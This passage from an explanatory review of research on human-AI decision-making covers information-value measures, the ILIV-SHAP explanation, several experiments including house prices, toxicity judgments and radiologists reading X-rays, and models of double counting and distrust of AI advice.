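They also estimated how much an agent could learn from four kinds of explanation alone. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, score parts of the input by their influence on the prediction. The other two show a similar case that received either the same prediction or the opposite one. The similar cases contained more information than the scores, but all four contained much less than the features of the case itself.

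The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost none of the available information. However, Guo, Ustun and Hullman generated these decisions by applying a rule to findings from radiology reports, rather than collecting them from doctors, so the result may reflect the rule more than the radiologists' knowledge.

### Whether the values match people's results

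Guo, Ustun and Hullman compared the three values in two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the decisions people made without explanations contained only about a fifth of the available information, which left a lot of room for improvement. This is consistent with the improvements of about 10 percentage points with highlighted words and 8 with similar reviews. In another part of Bansal and colleagues' study, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Almost none of the explanations could add information to people's decisions, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. An analysis beforehand could have identified the second task as unpromising.

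But randomly highlighted words also raised accuracy in the hotel-review experiment, by 7 points. People in this experiment followed the AI too rarely, so anything that made its advice more persuasive would probably have raised their scores. The improvement from the real highlights is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything from them.

In a third demonstration, the most useful explanation for a rational agent differed from the most useful one for an imperfect judge. The task was to tell whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judge. The explanations described one to five patterns in the first model's internal activity. These patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks such activity into simpler parts.

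For a rational agent, three patterns contained nearly all the available information. The simulated judge's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three patterns and by 4 with five. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think this suggests that the judge failed to extract all the information it had. The result is also a reason to keep some redundant parts of an explanation, since a second description may help someone who missed the point of the first.

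### Explaining what a prediction adds

An explanation could instead focus on what the AI's prediction adds to human judgment. Guo and colleagues designed such an explanation, ILIV-SHAP, by combining SHAP with the instance-level information value.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features of the case. Each feature's credit is its Shapley value, the average change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known. In the SHAP explanation for one house, a three-car garage raised the predicted price by $17,600.

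ILIV-SHAP divides up the gain in payoff instead of the prediction. At each step, a rational agent sees people's own guess and a partial prediction based on the features revealed so far. The agent treats the partial prediction as if it were the AI's real one and acts on it. A feature's credit is the average improvement in the agent's payoff when that feature arrives:

credit of a feature = average over all orders of (information value with the feature − information value without it)

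The credits are supposed to identify the features through which the AI adds to human judgment, but they can also go to features people already consider. Suppose the average house sells for $200,000 and the AI predicts every price exactly. One house is worth $40,000 more than average because of its size and another $10,000 more because of a renovation. People have fully accounted for the size but ignored the renovation.

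SHAP gives size 80% of the credit for the prediction, and so does ILIV-SHAP when squared error is the scoring rule. The AI is always right, so the agent relies on it completely, and a partial prediction that leaves out size misleads the agent even though people's guesses already reflect size. The two methods also give the same shares with an imperfect AI, as long as the features' effects are additive and each extra dollar in the prediction changes the agent's answer by the same amount. ILIV-SHAP can therefore rank features differently from SHAP only when these conditions don't hold, although it can still show whether the total gain is large or small.

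### The house-price experiment

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of AI model and the new explanation in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. They presented a revised version of the paper, titled *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

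The 421 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. They saw six features of each house, four of which had clear labels: year built, living area, garage capacity and number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials and finish, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales.

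One AI model learned from all six features, with some noise added to them, and the other learned only from the four with clear labels. The two models were about equally accurate, but the first had more complementary information because it had learned how the two disguised features related to price.

Participants saw the prediction alone, with ordinary SHAP, or with both SHAP and ILIV-SHAP. In the last condition, the screen ranked the features and highlighted those through which the AI added the most information. The researchers had calculated the added information from a separate group's guesses. Each of the six combinations of model and explanation had 62 to 79 participants.

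The table shows how much the average error fell between the first and second estimates, in percentage points of the house's price, according to the revised paper:

| AI model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complementary information | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Less complementary information | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the more complementary model, participants made better decisions with the new explanation than with ordinary SHAP (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). With the new explanation, participants also made better decisions using the more complementary model than using the other model (p < 0.001). These results fit the idea that highlighting complementary information helps people use it.

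Without an explanation, though, the less complementary model reduced errors slightly more, by 6.33 points compared with 5.96. Judging from the reported spread of results, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Over all three conditions, the more complementary model was ahead by only about 0.3 points, which was not significant either with a correction for running four tests (p = 0.555) or without it (p of about 0.14). A designer who showed only predictions would have had no clear benefit from choosing the more complementary model.

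When the model had less complementary information, ILIV-SHAP also did about 1 point worse than no explanation. Averaged over both models, the error fell by 6.14 points with ILIV-SHAP, 6.03 with ordinary SHAP and 6.15 with no explanation. Anyone considering ILIV-SHAP should therefore first check that the AI has substantial complementary information.

The p-values are probably too low, because the tests treat each participant's 12 estimates as independent. If a tenth of the variation in improvement came from lasting differences between participants, the p-value would rise to about 0.07 for the comparison of the new explanation with ordinary SHAP, and to about 0.15 for the comparison with no explanation.

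The first version of the paper reported somewhat different results, using a preregistered regression that allows for differences between participants. With the more complementary model, the error fell by 7.11 points with the new explanation, 5.20 with ordinary SHAP and 6.50 with no explanation. Overall, the error fell by 6.27 points with this model and 5.65 with the other, a larger gap than in the later version. The new explanation's advantage over ordinary SHAP is clear in both versions, but its advantage over no explanation is less certain because the intervals overlap in the first version.

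Participants don't seem to have improved simply by copying the AI more. With the more complementary model and the new explanation, their final estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 30% of the house's price, compared with 21% with ordinary SHAP and 23% with no explanation. But a few extreme answers heavily influence these averages.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing the right features from the effect of ranking and highlighting any features. The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment show why this matters. A condition that ranked and highlighted features in some other way would have shown whether the information values were responsible for the effect.

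### Comparing information value across four tasks

Guo and colleagues also checked whether AI advice had helped more in tasks where it had more complementary information. They used data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022, with 34,783 answers from 1,088 participants on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Participants stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's advice. The table uses squared error, so a larger reduction means a bigger improvement:

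| Task | Complementary information value of the advice | Error before advice | Error after advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the information value predicts how much team decisions improve. Decisions did improve the most in the two tasks with the highest values, but errors fell two and a half times as much in Cities as in Census, even though the advice had a higher information value in Census. Sampling error in the information values is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% intervals for the two tasks don't overlap.

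Four tasks are too few to establish a relationship. A random ranking would match the order of the improvements at least this well one time in six. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much people know about the subject and how readily they accept advice on it.

The information values may be too high. In the Art task, a rational agent with the advice and people's first answers would have a squared error of at most 0.243 − 0.177 = 0.066. Calibrated forecasts that were always 93% confident would have about the same error. Overfitting may have inflated the values, as it may have with the deepfake videos. If it inflated them more in some tasks than in others, it could also have changed how the tasks rank.

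### When the most informative signal doesn't help

A later experiment is a clearer case of people gaining nothing from a highly informative signal. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search a text for information that an existing recommendation had missed. They rewarded it for pointing out findings that would help a rational agent decide better than it could with the recommendation alone.

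In a preregistered study, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large group of annotators. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, and each person worked under four conditions in random order:

| Additional help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Hints from a method that ignores the existing verdict | 48.0% |
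| A second AI's verdict, without an explanation | 48.2% |
| Hints from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The second AI's verdict had the highest information value, but it didn't help. The ComplLLM hints named a pattern such as "promotes violence", quoted an excerpt from the reply and explained the pattern in a sentence. People may have found these hints easier to use because they could compare them with the text, whereas a bare verdict gave them no reason to prefer it to the first AI's. The benefit varied considerably from person to person.

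The size of the improvement is harder to explain. In the full data set, the demographic group's verdict was right about 85% of the time, and the hints could raise a rational agent's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, to 88%. Participants gained 11 points but still scored far below what they could expect from copying the verdict, unless the study's conversations were unusually difficult. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better use of information participants already had.

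Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when a language model predicted which scientific papers a conference would accept. The model was right 76.6% of the time with the papers and their human reviews, and 78.9% when it also received hints that ComplLLM had drawn from those reviews. The hints added no information to the reviews, so a rational agent would gain nothing from them, but this model used the reviews imperfectly.

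Complementary information value doesn't limit how much people can improve, because they may also start to use their existing information better. A high value doesn't guarantee any improvement either. The measure is more useful for ruling out tasks where even perfect use of the signals would gain little, and for identifying information that could raise the best possible score. To choose between two promising models or explanations, a designer still has to test them with their intended users, in the form those users will see.

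## Double counting and distrust as sources of loss

A large reliance loss shows that a person followed the AI too often or too rarely, but not why. The person may distrust the AI, or may not realise what its advice is based on. Discrimination loss doesn't show the cause either. Some researchers have therefore modelled the person's reasoning, concentrating on two errors: giving the AI's advice too little weight, and counting the same evidence twice because both the person and the AI relied on it.

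### The benefit of advice as a value minus a penalty

Amin and colleagues compare a person's expected loss with and without the AI, and show that the difference has two parts:

benefit of the AI's advice = marginal value of the AI − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is what the AI would add to the person's knowledge if the person used it perfectly. The penalty is how far, on average, the person's action is from the best one. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

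For squared error, the proof takes a few lines. Let Y be the outcome, b the best estimate given everything the person and the AI report, and c the estimate the person actually chooses. Then:

(Y − c)² = (Y − b)² + 2(Y − b)(b − c) + (b − c)²

The middle term averages to zero. For any given combination of signals, b − c is a fixed number, and Y − b averages to zero because b is the average of Y in those cases. The person's expected error is therefore the best attainable error plus the average of (b − c)². Subtracting this from the person's error without the AI gives:

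benefit = (error alone − best error with the AI) − average of (b − c)²

The same result holds for the logarithmic score, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best probability and the chosen one.

For yes-or-no accuracy, the benefit is still the AI's marginal value minus the penalty, although the penalty is no longer an average distance of this kind. In the 100-image example, the marginal value is 14 points and the penalty is 7.4 points, the amount by which the person falls short of the benchmark. The benefit is the remaining 6.6 points, the person's improvement from 70 to 76.6. Reliance loss and discrimination loss add up to the same 7.4 points as the penalty.

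The identity assumes that people who decide alone make the best use of what they know. If they don't, the benefit can exceed the marginal value, as may have happened with the ComplLLM hints in the toxicity experiment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a pool of separate cues. The person and the AI each see some of these cues, and *information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. *Correlation neglect* means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence despite the overlap.

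Suppose an appraiser values a house using nine recent sales nearby. An AI reports the average of five sales, four of which the appraiser has already used, so the overlap is 80%. With prices in thousands of dollars, each sale price differs from the house's true value by an independent error with a variance of 100, so a typical error is $10,000. The usual price in the area is as good a guide as one more sale.

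| How the appraiser uses the AI | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 100 / 10 = 10 |
| Adds only the one new sale | 100 / 11 = 9.09 |
| Treats all five sales as new | 10.22 |

In the last row, the appraiser thinks there are 15 pieces of evidence: the usual price, nine sales and five more sales. The four shared sales get a weight of 2/15 each, and the other seven pieces get 1/15 each. The expected squared error is 100 × (7 × 1² + 4 × 2²) / 15² = 10.22.

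The AI's marginal value is 0.91 and the penalty is 1.13, so the advice makes the appraiser's estimate slightly worse. The AI supplied a useful new sale, but the appraiser also gave four familiar sales twice the weight they deserved, which hurt the estimate more than the new sale helped it.

### When advice helps, harms or makes the person unnecessary

If the AI uses a sales and the overlap is λ, the double-counting appraiser's error is:

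expected squared error = 100 × (1/T + 2λa/T²), where T = 10 + a

The AI alone has an error of 100/(1 + a), and the appraiser alone has an error of 10. Comparing the three shows who does best as the AI improves. The table treats the number of sales as continuous:

| Overlap | Appraiser alone is best | Appraiser with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | up to 16.9 sales | above 16.9 |
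| 80% | below 6 sales | 6 to 10.2 | above 10.2 |
| 98% | below 9 sales | never | above 9 |

These rows illustrate the three regimes that Amin and colleagues describe. When overlap is below 50%, the AI brings more new evidence than old, so even someone who double counts benefits from a weak AI. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. When overlap is very high, the person with the AI is never the best choice. The upper cutoff, 95% in this example, depends on how much the person knows compared with what anyone would know beforehand.

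A rational appraiser would never do worse with the AI than without it, or worse than the AI alone. This appraiser can do worse only because they mistake old evidence for new. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing displays that reduce double counting. In this case, marking the one sale the appraiser hadn't seen would be enough to prevent the error.

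### Whether automation eventually wins

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. In every row of the table, a strong enough AI does better alone than in a team with a person.

The conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that a better AI draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, so the overlap stays roughly constant. At 80% overlap, an AI with 10 sales has eight of the appraiser's nine, and one with 11.25 has all nine. As the AI improves in this model, it therefore gradually gains all the information the person has.

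Rearranging their condition makes this clearer. Let h be the number of cues the person has, a the number the AI has, and p the weight of what everyone knows beforehand (1 in the example). The AI alone beats the double-counting person only if:

share of the person's cues that the AI also has > ½ × (1 + h / (p + a))

The right-hand side is always more than one half. If five of the appraiser's nine cues came from walking through the house and are not in any database, the AI can never have more than four ninths of the appraiser's evidence. It will therefore never overtake the appraiser who uses its advice, no matter how many sales it adds. As it adds sales, though, the appraiser's contribution would become tiny and might not justify the fee.

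So automation is the better choice in this model if the AI can acquire most of what the person knows and the person never learns to discount the overlap. Amin and colleagues accept that the overlap can change when an AI gains access to new kinds of data or when people shift their attention to other evidence. The result is a useful warning about expertise that consists mainly of information an AI can also obtain, but it is much weaker for a doctor whose examination of the patient provides information the AI lacks.

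### How distrust can offset double counting

The same six researchers added distrust to the model in a follow-up. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, consider a worker who makes a yes-or-no decision. A worker who ignores overlap combines the evidence like this:

combined log-odds = own log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds

Trust is 1 if the worker gives the AI's evidence full weight and lower if they discount it. A second number, awareness, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who corrects for it fully. Kong and colleagues divide the worker's lost accuracy as follows:

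correlation-neglect cost = rational accuracy − accuracy with the worker's awareness and full trust

undertrust cost = accuracy with the worker's awareness and full trust − actual accuracy

The undertrust cost can be negative. Suppose the double-counting appraiser gives the AI's five sales only a third of their normal weight. The expected squared error falls from 10.22 to 9.71, which is also lower than the 10 from ignoring the AI. Splitting the appraiser's loss in the same way gives a correlation-neglect cost of 1.13 and an undertrust cost of −0.51. The appraiser still doesn't know which sales are new, but distrust has reduced the extra weight on the old ones. Persuading this appraiser to trust the AI fully would raise the error back to 10.22.

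Kong and colleagues prove that undertrust can't help in this way if the AI is at least as capable as the worker. With a strong AI, too little trust wastes good evidence and makes automation attractive at a lower level of AI capability. A worker with a trust of 0.285, for example, does worse than the AI alone once the AI's evidence is about 2.3 times as strong as their own, even if the two sets of evidence don't overlap.

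### Estimates from ChatBench

That figure of 0.285 is Kong and colleagues' estimate for real workers. They used ChatBench, a public data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and stated their confidence, saw a reply from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

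To estimate the loss from undertrust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagree. The rule picks the answer that seems more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question.

| AI | Workers with the AI | AI alone | Simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | 78.1% |

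With GPT-4o, the rule follows the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and gains 2.6 points. With Llama-3.1-8b, it loses 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could judge the reasoning in each reply, which the rule does not use.

Greater trust could have gained more than the 2.6 points. Workers would have gained 3.3 points by copying GPT-4o every time, which is fairly strong evidence that they trusted it too little. Copying either model would also have beaten the simulated rule.

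The claim that workers gave the AI about a quarter of its rational weight is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues measure the AI's evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, and estimate trust from how closely the workers' accuracy follows that record. By their counts, workers were right in about 92% of cases where the AI was right and 35% of cases where it was wrong. When workers spot a mistake and overrule the AI, their accuracy follows its record less closely, so good judgment can lower the estimate of trust. The estimate also depends on how reliable an AI is assumed to be when it has answered a question correctly on every attempt. Different assumptions give values from 0.22 to 0.37, all well below full trust.

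The data provide much less evidence about double counting. The workers' awareness of overlap is about 0.3 by one method and 1 by another, so Kong and colleagues do not report a correlation-neglect cost. Their preferred estimates of overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b. In their model, even workers who ignore overlap and trust the AI fully are better off with its advice unless overlap exceeds 50%, so low trust could have prevented little harm here.

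The method is meant to separate the two errors by pairing the same workers with different AIs. But in ChatBench each worker saw only one AI, so the comparison relies on random assignment having produced two similar groups. Both groups responded to right advice in almost the same way, and likewise to wrong advice, which supports the comparison.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

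Double counting is easier to see in an experiment with professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 of them to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They reported the probability of each condition and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

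The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks before seeing a patient again.
- 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The first design avoids memory effects. The other two show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes with the AI. Accuracy here means how close an assessment is to the opinions of five experienced chest specialists.

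The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their reports moved 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they confidently ruled a condition out and reduced it when they were uncertain.

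To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what a rational radiologist would have reported. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's own unaided reports. This gave them a Bayesian benchmark for each case, which they compared with what the radiologist reported after seeing the AI. They described the difference with two weights:

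reported log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × own log-odds

A rational radiologist has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that adds to their own. In the best-fitting model, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of theirs. Agarwal and colleagues use *automation neglect* for giving the AI too little weight relative to oneself. They use *signal dependence neglect*, a more general form of correlation neglect, for treating the two sets of evidence as independent.

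Automation neglect alone can't explain why advice did harm. If radiologists weigh their own evidence correctly and only underweight the AI's, their belief moves towards the rational one, but not all the way. Whenever this changes their decision, the rational decision would have changed too, so these changes improve decisions on average.

Ignoring the dependence can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. On its own, that prediction makes the condition seem more likely. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to report 60%, then 30% is surprisingly low and probably a reason to become less worried.

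Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how someone who ignored the dependence would respond to the AI. The table shows the change in the average distance between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict:

| Expected response to the AI | Share of assessments | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
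| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, which matches the lack of an average benefit. The pattern is good evidence that radiologists didn't account for what they and the AI had both seen in the X-ray. That conclusion depends on their unaided reports capturing all the information they had in common with the AI.

If this account is right, simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would be risky. They would use its new information better, but they would also move further in the wrong direction in other cases.

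Agarwal and colleagues instead worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. For one common finding, they would involve a radiologist in at most 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best arrangement therefore varied between cases in a single task, whereas Amin and colleagues choose one arrangement for all cases. The AI was a 2019 model that used only the X-ray, so the exact shares may not apply to newer systems.

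### How these costs relate to reliance and discrimination loss

Kong and colleagues attribute reliance loss to trust and discrimination loss to awareness of overlap. Linking trust to reliance loss is often reasonable, because a distrustful person tends to follow the AI too rarely, but distrust also affects which advice the person follows.

Suppose a worker and an AI have evidence that does not overlap, and they disagree about two questions. On the first, the AI's evidence favours its answer by 9 to 1 and the worker's evidence favours the other answer by 4 to 1. On the second, the AI's odds are 3 to 1 and the worker's are 1.5 to 1. A rational worker would follow the AI both times. A trust of 0.5 halves the AI's log-odds, which reduces its odds from 9 to 3 on the first question and from 3 to about 1.7 on the second. The worker then overrules the AI on the first question and follows it on the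 second. But the AI's advantage was larger on the first, so an agent who could follow it only once would have done so there. Over 100 such pairs, the worker's distrust causes a reliance loss of 33 points and a discrimination loss of 5.

The link between double counting and discrimination loss is weaker still. In Kong and colleagues' model, if both answers are equally likely beforehand, the decision depends only on the weight of the AI's evidence relative to the worker's own. When the AI and the worker are equally capable, a worker who ignores the overlap still weights both equally, as a rational worker would, and so makes the same decisions. Reliance loss and discrimination loss are then both zero. The worker's only error is overconfidence, which would show up as optimization loss if they reported probabilities.

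Two errors can also cancel out completely. Suppose a worker is right 76% of the time alone, the AI is right 69% of the time, and 90% of its cues overlap with the worker's. A rational worker would give the AI's evidence about 18% as much weight as their own. A worker who ignores the overlap but has a trust of 0.18 makes the same decisions as the rational worker. Their loss from correlation neglect is 0.8 points and their loss from undertrust is −0.8, so their reliance loss and discrimination loss are both zero.

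People who give an AI's advice little weight may distrust it, or they may be sensibly allowing for its overlap with what they already know. A designer could help tell these apart by giving each person advice from two AIs, one of which overlaps much more with that person's knowledge. Someone who understands the overlap should give that AI's advice less weight than the other's, while someone who distrusts AI would discount both equally.
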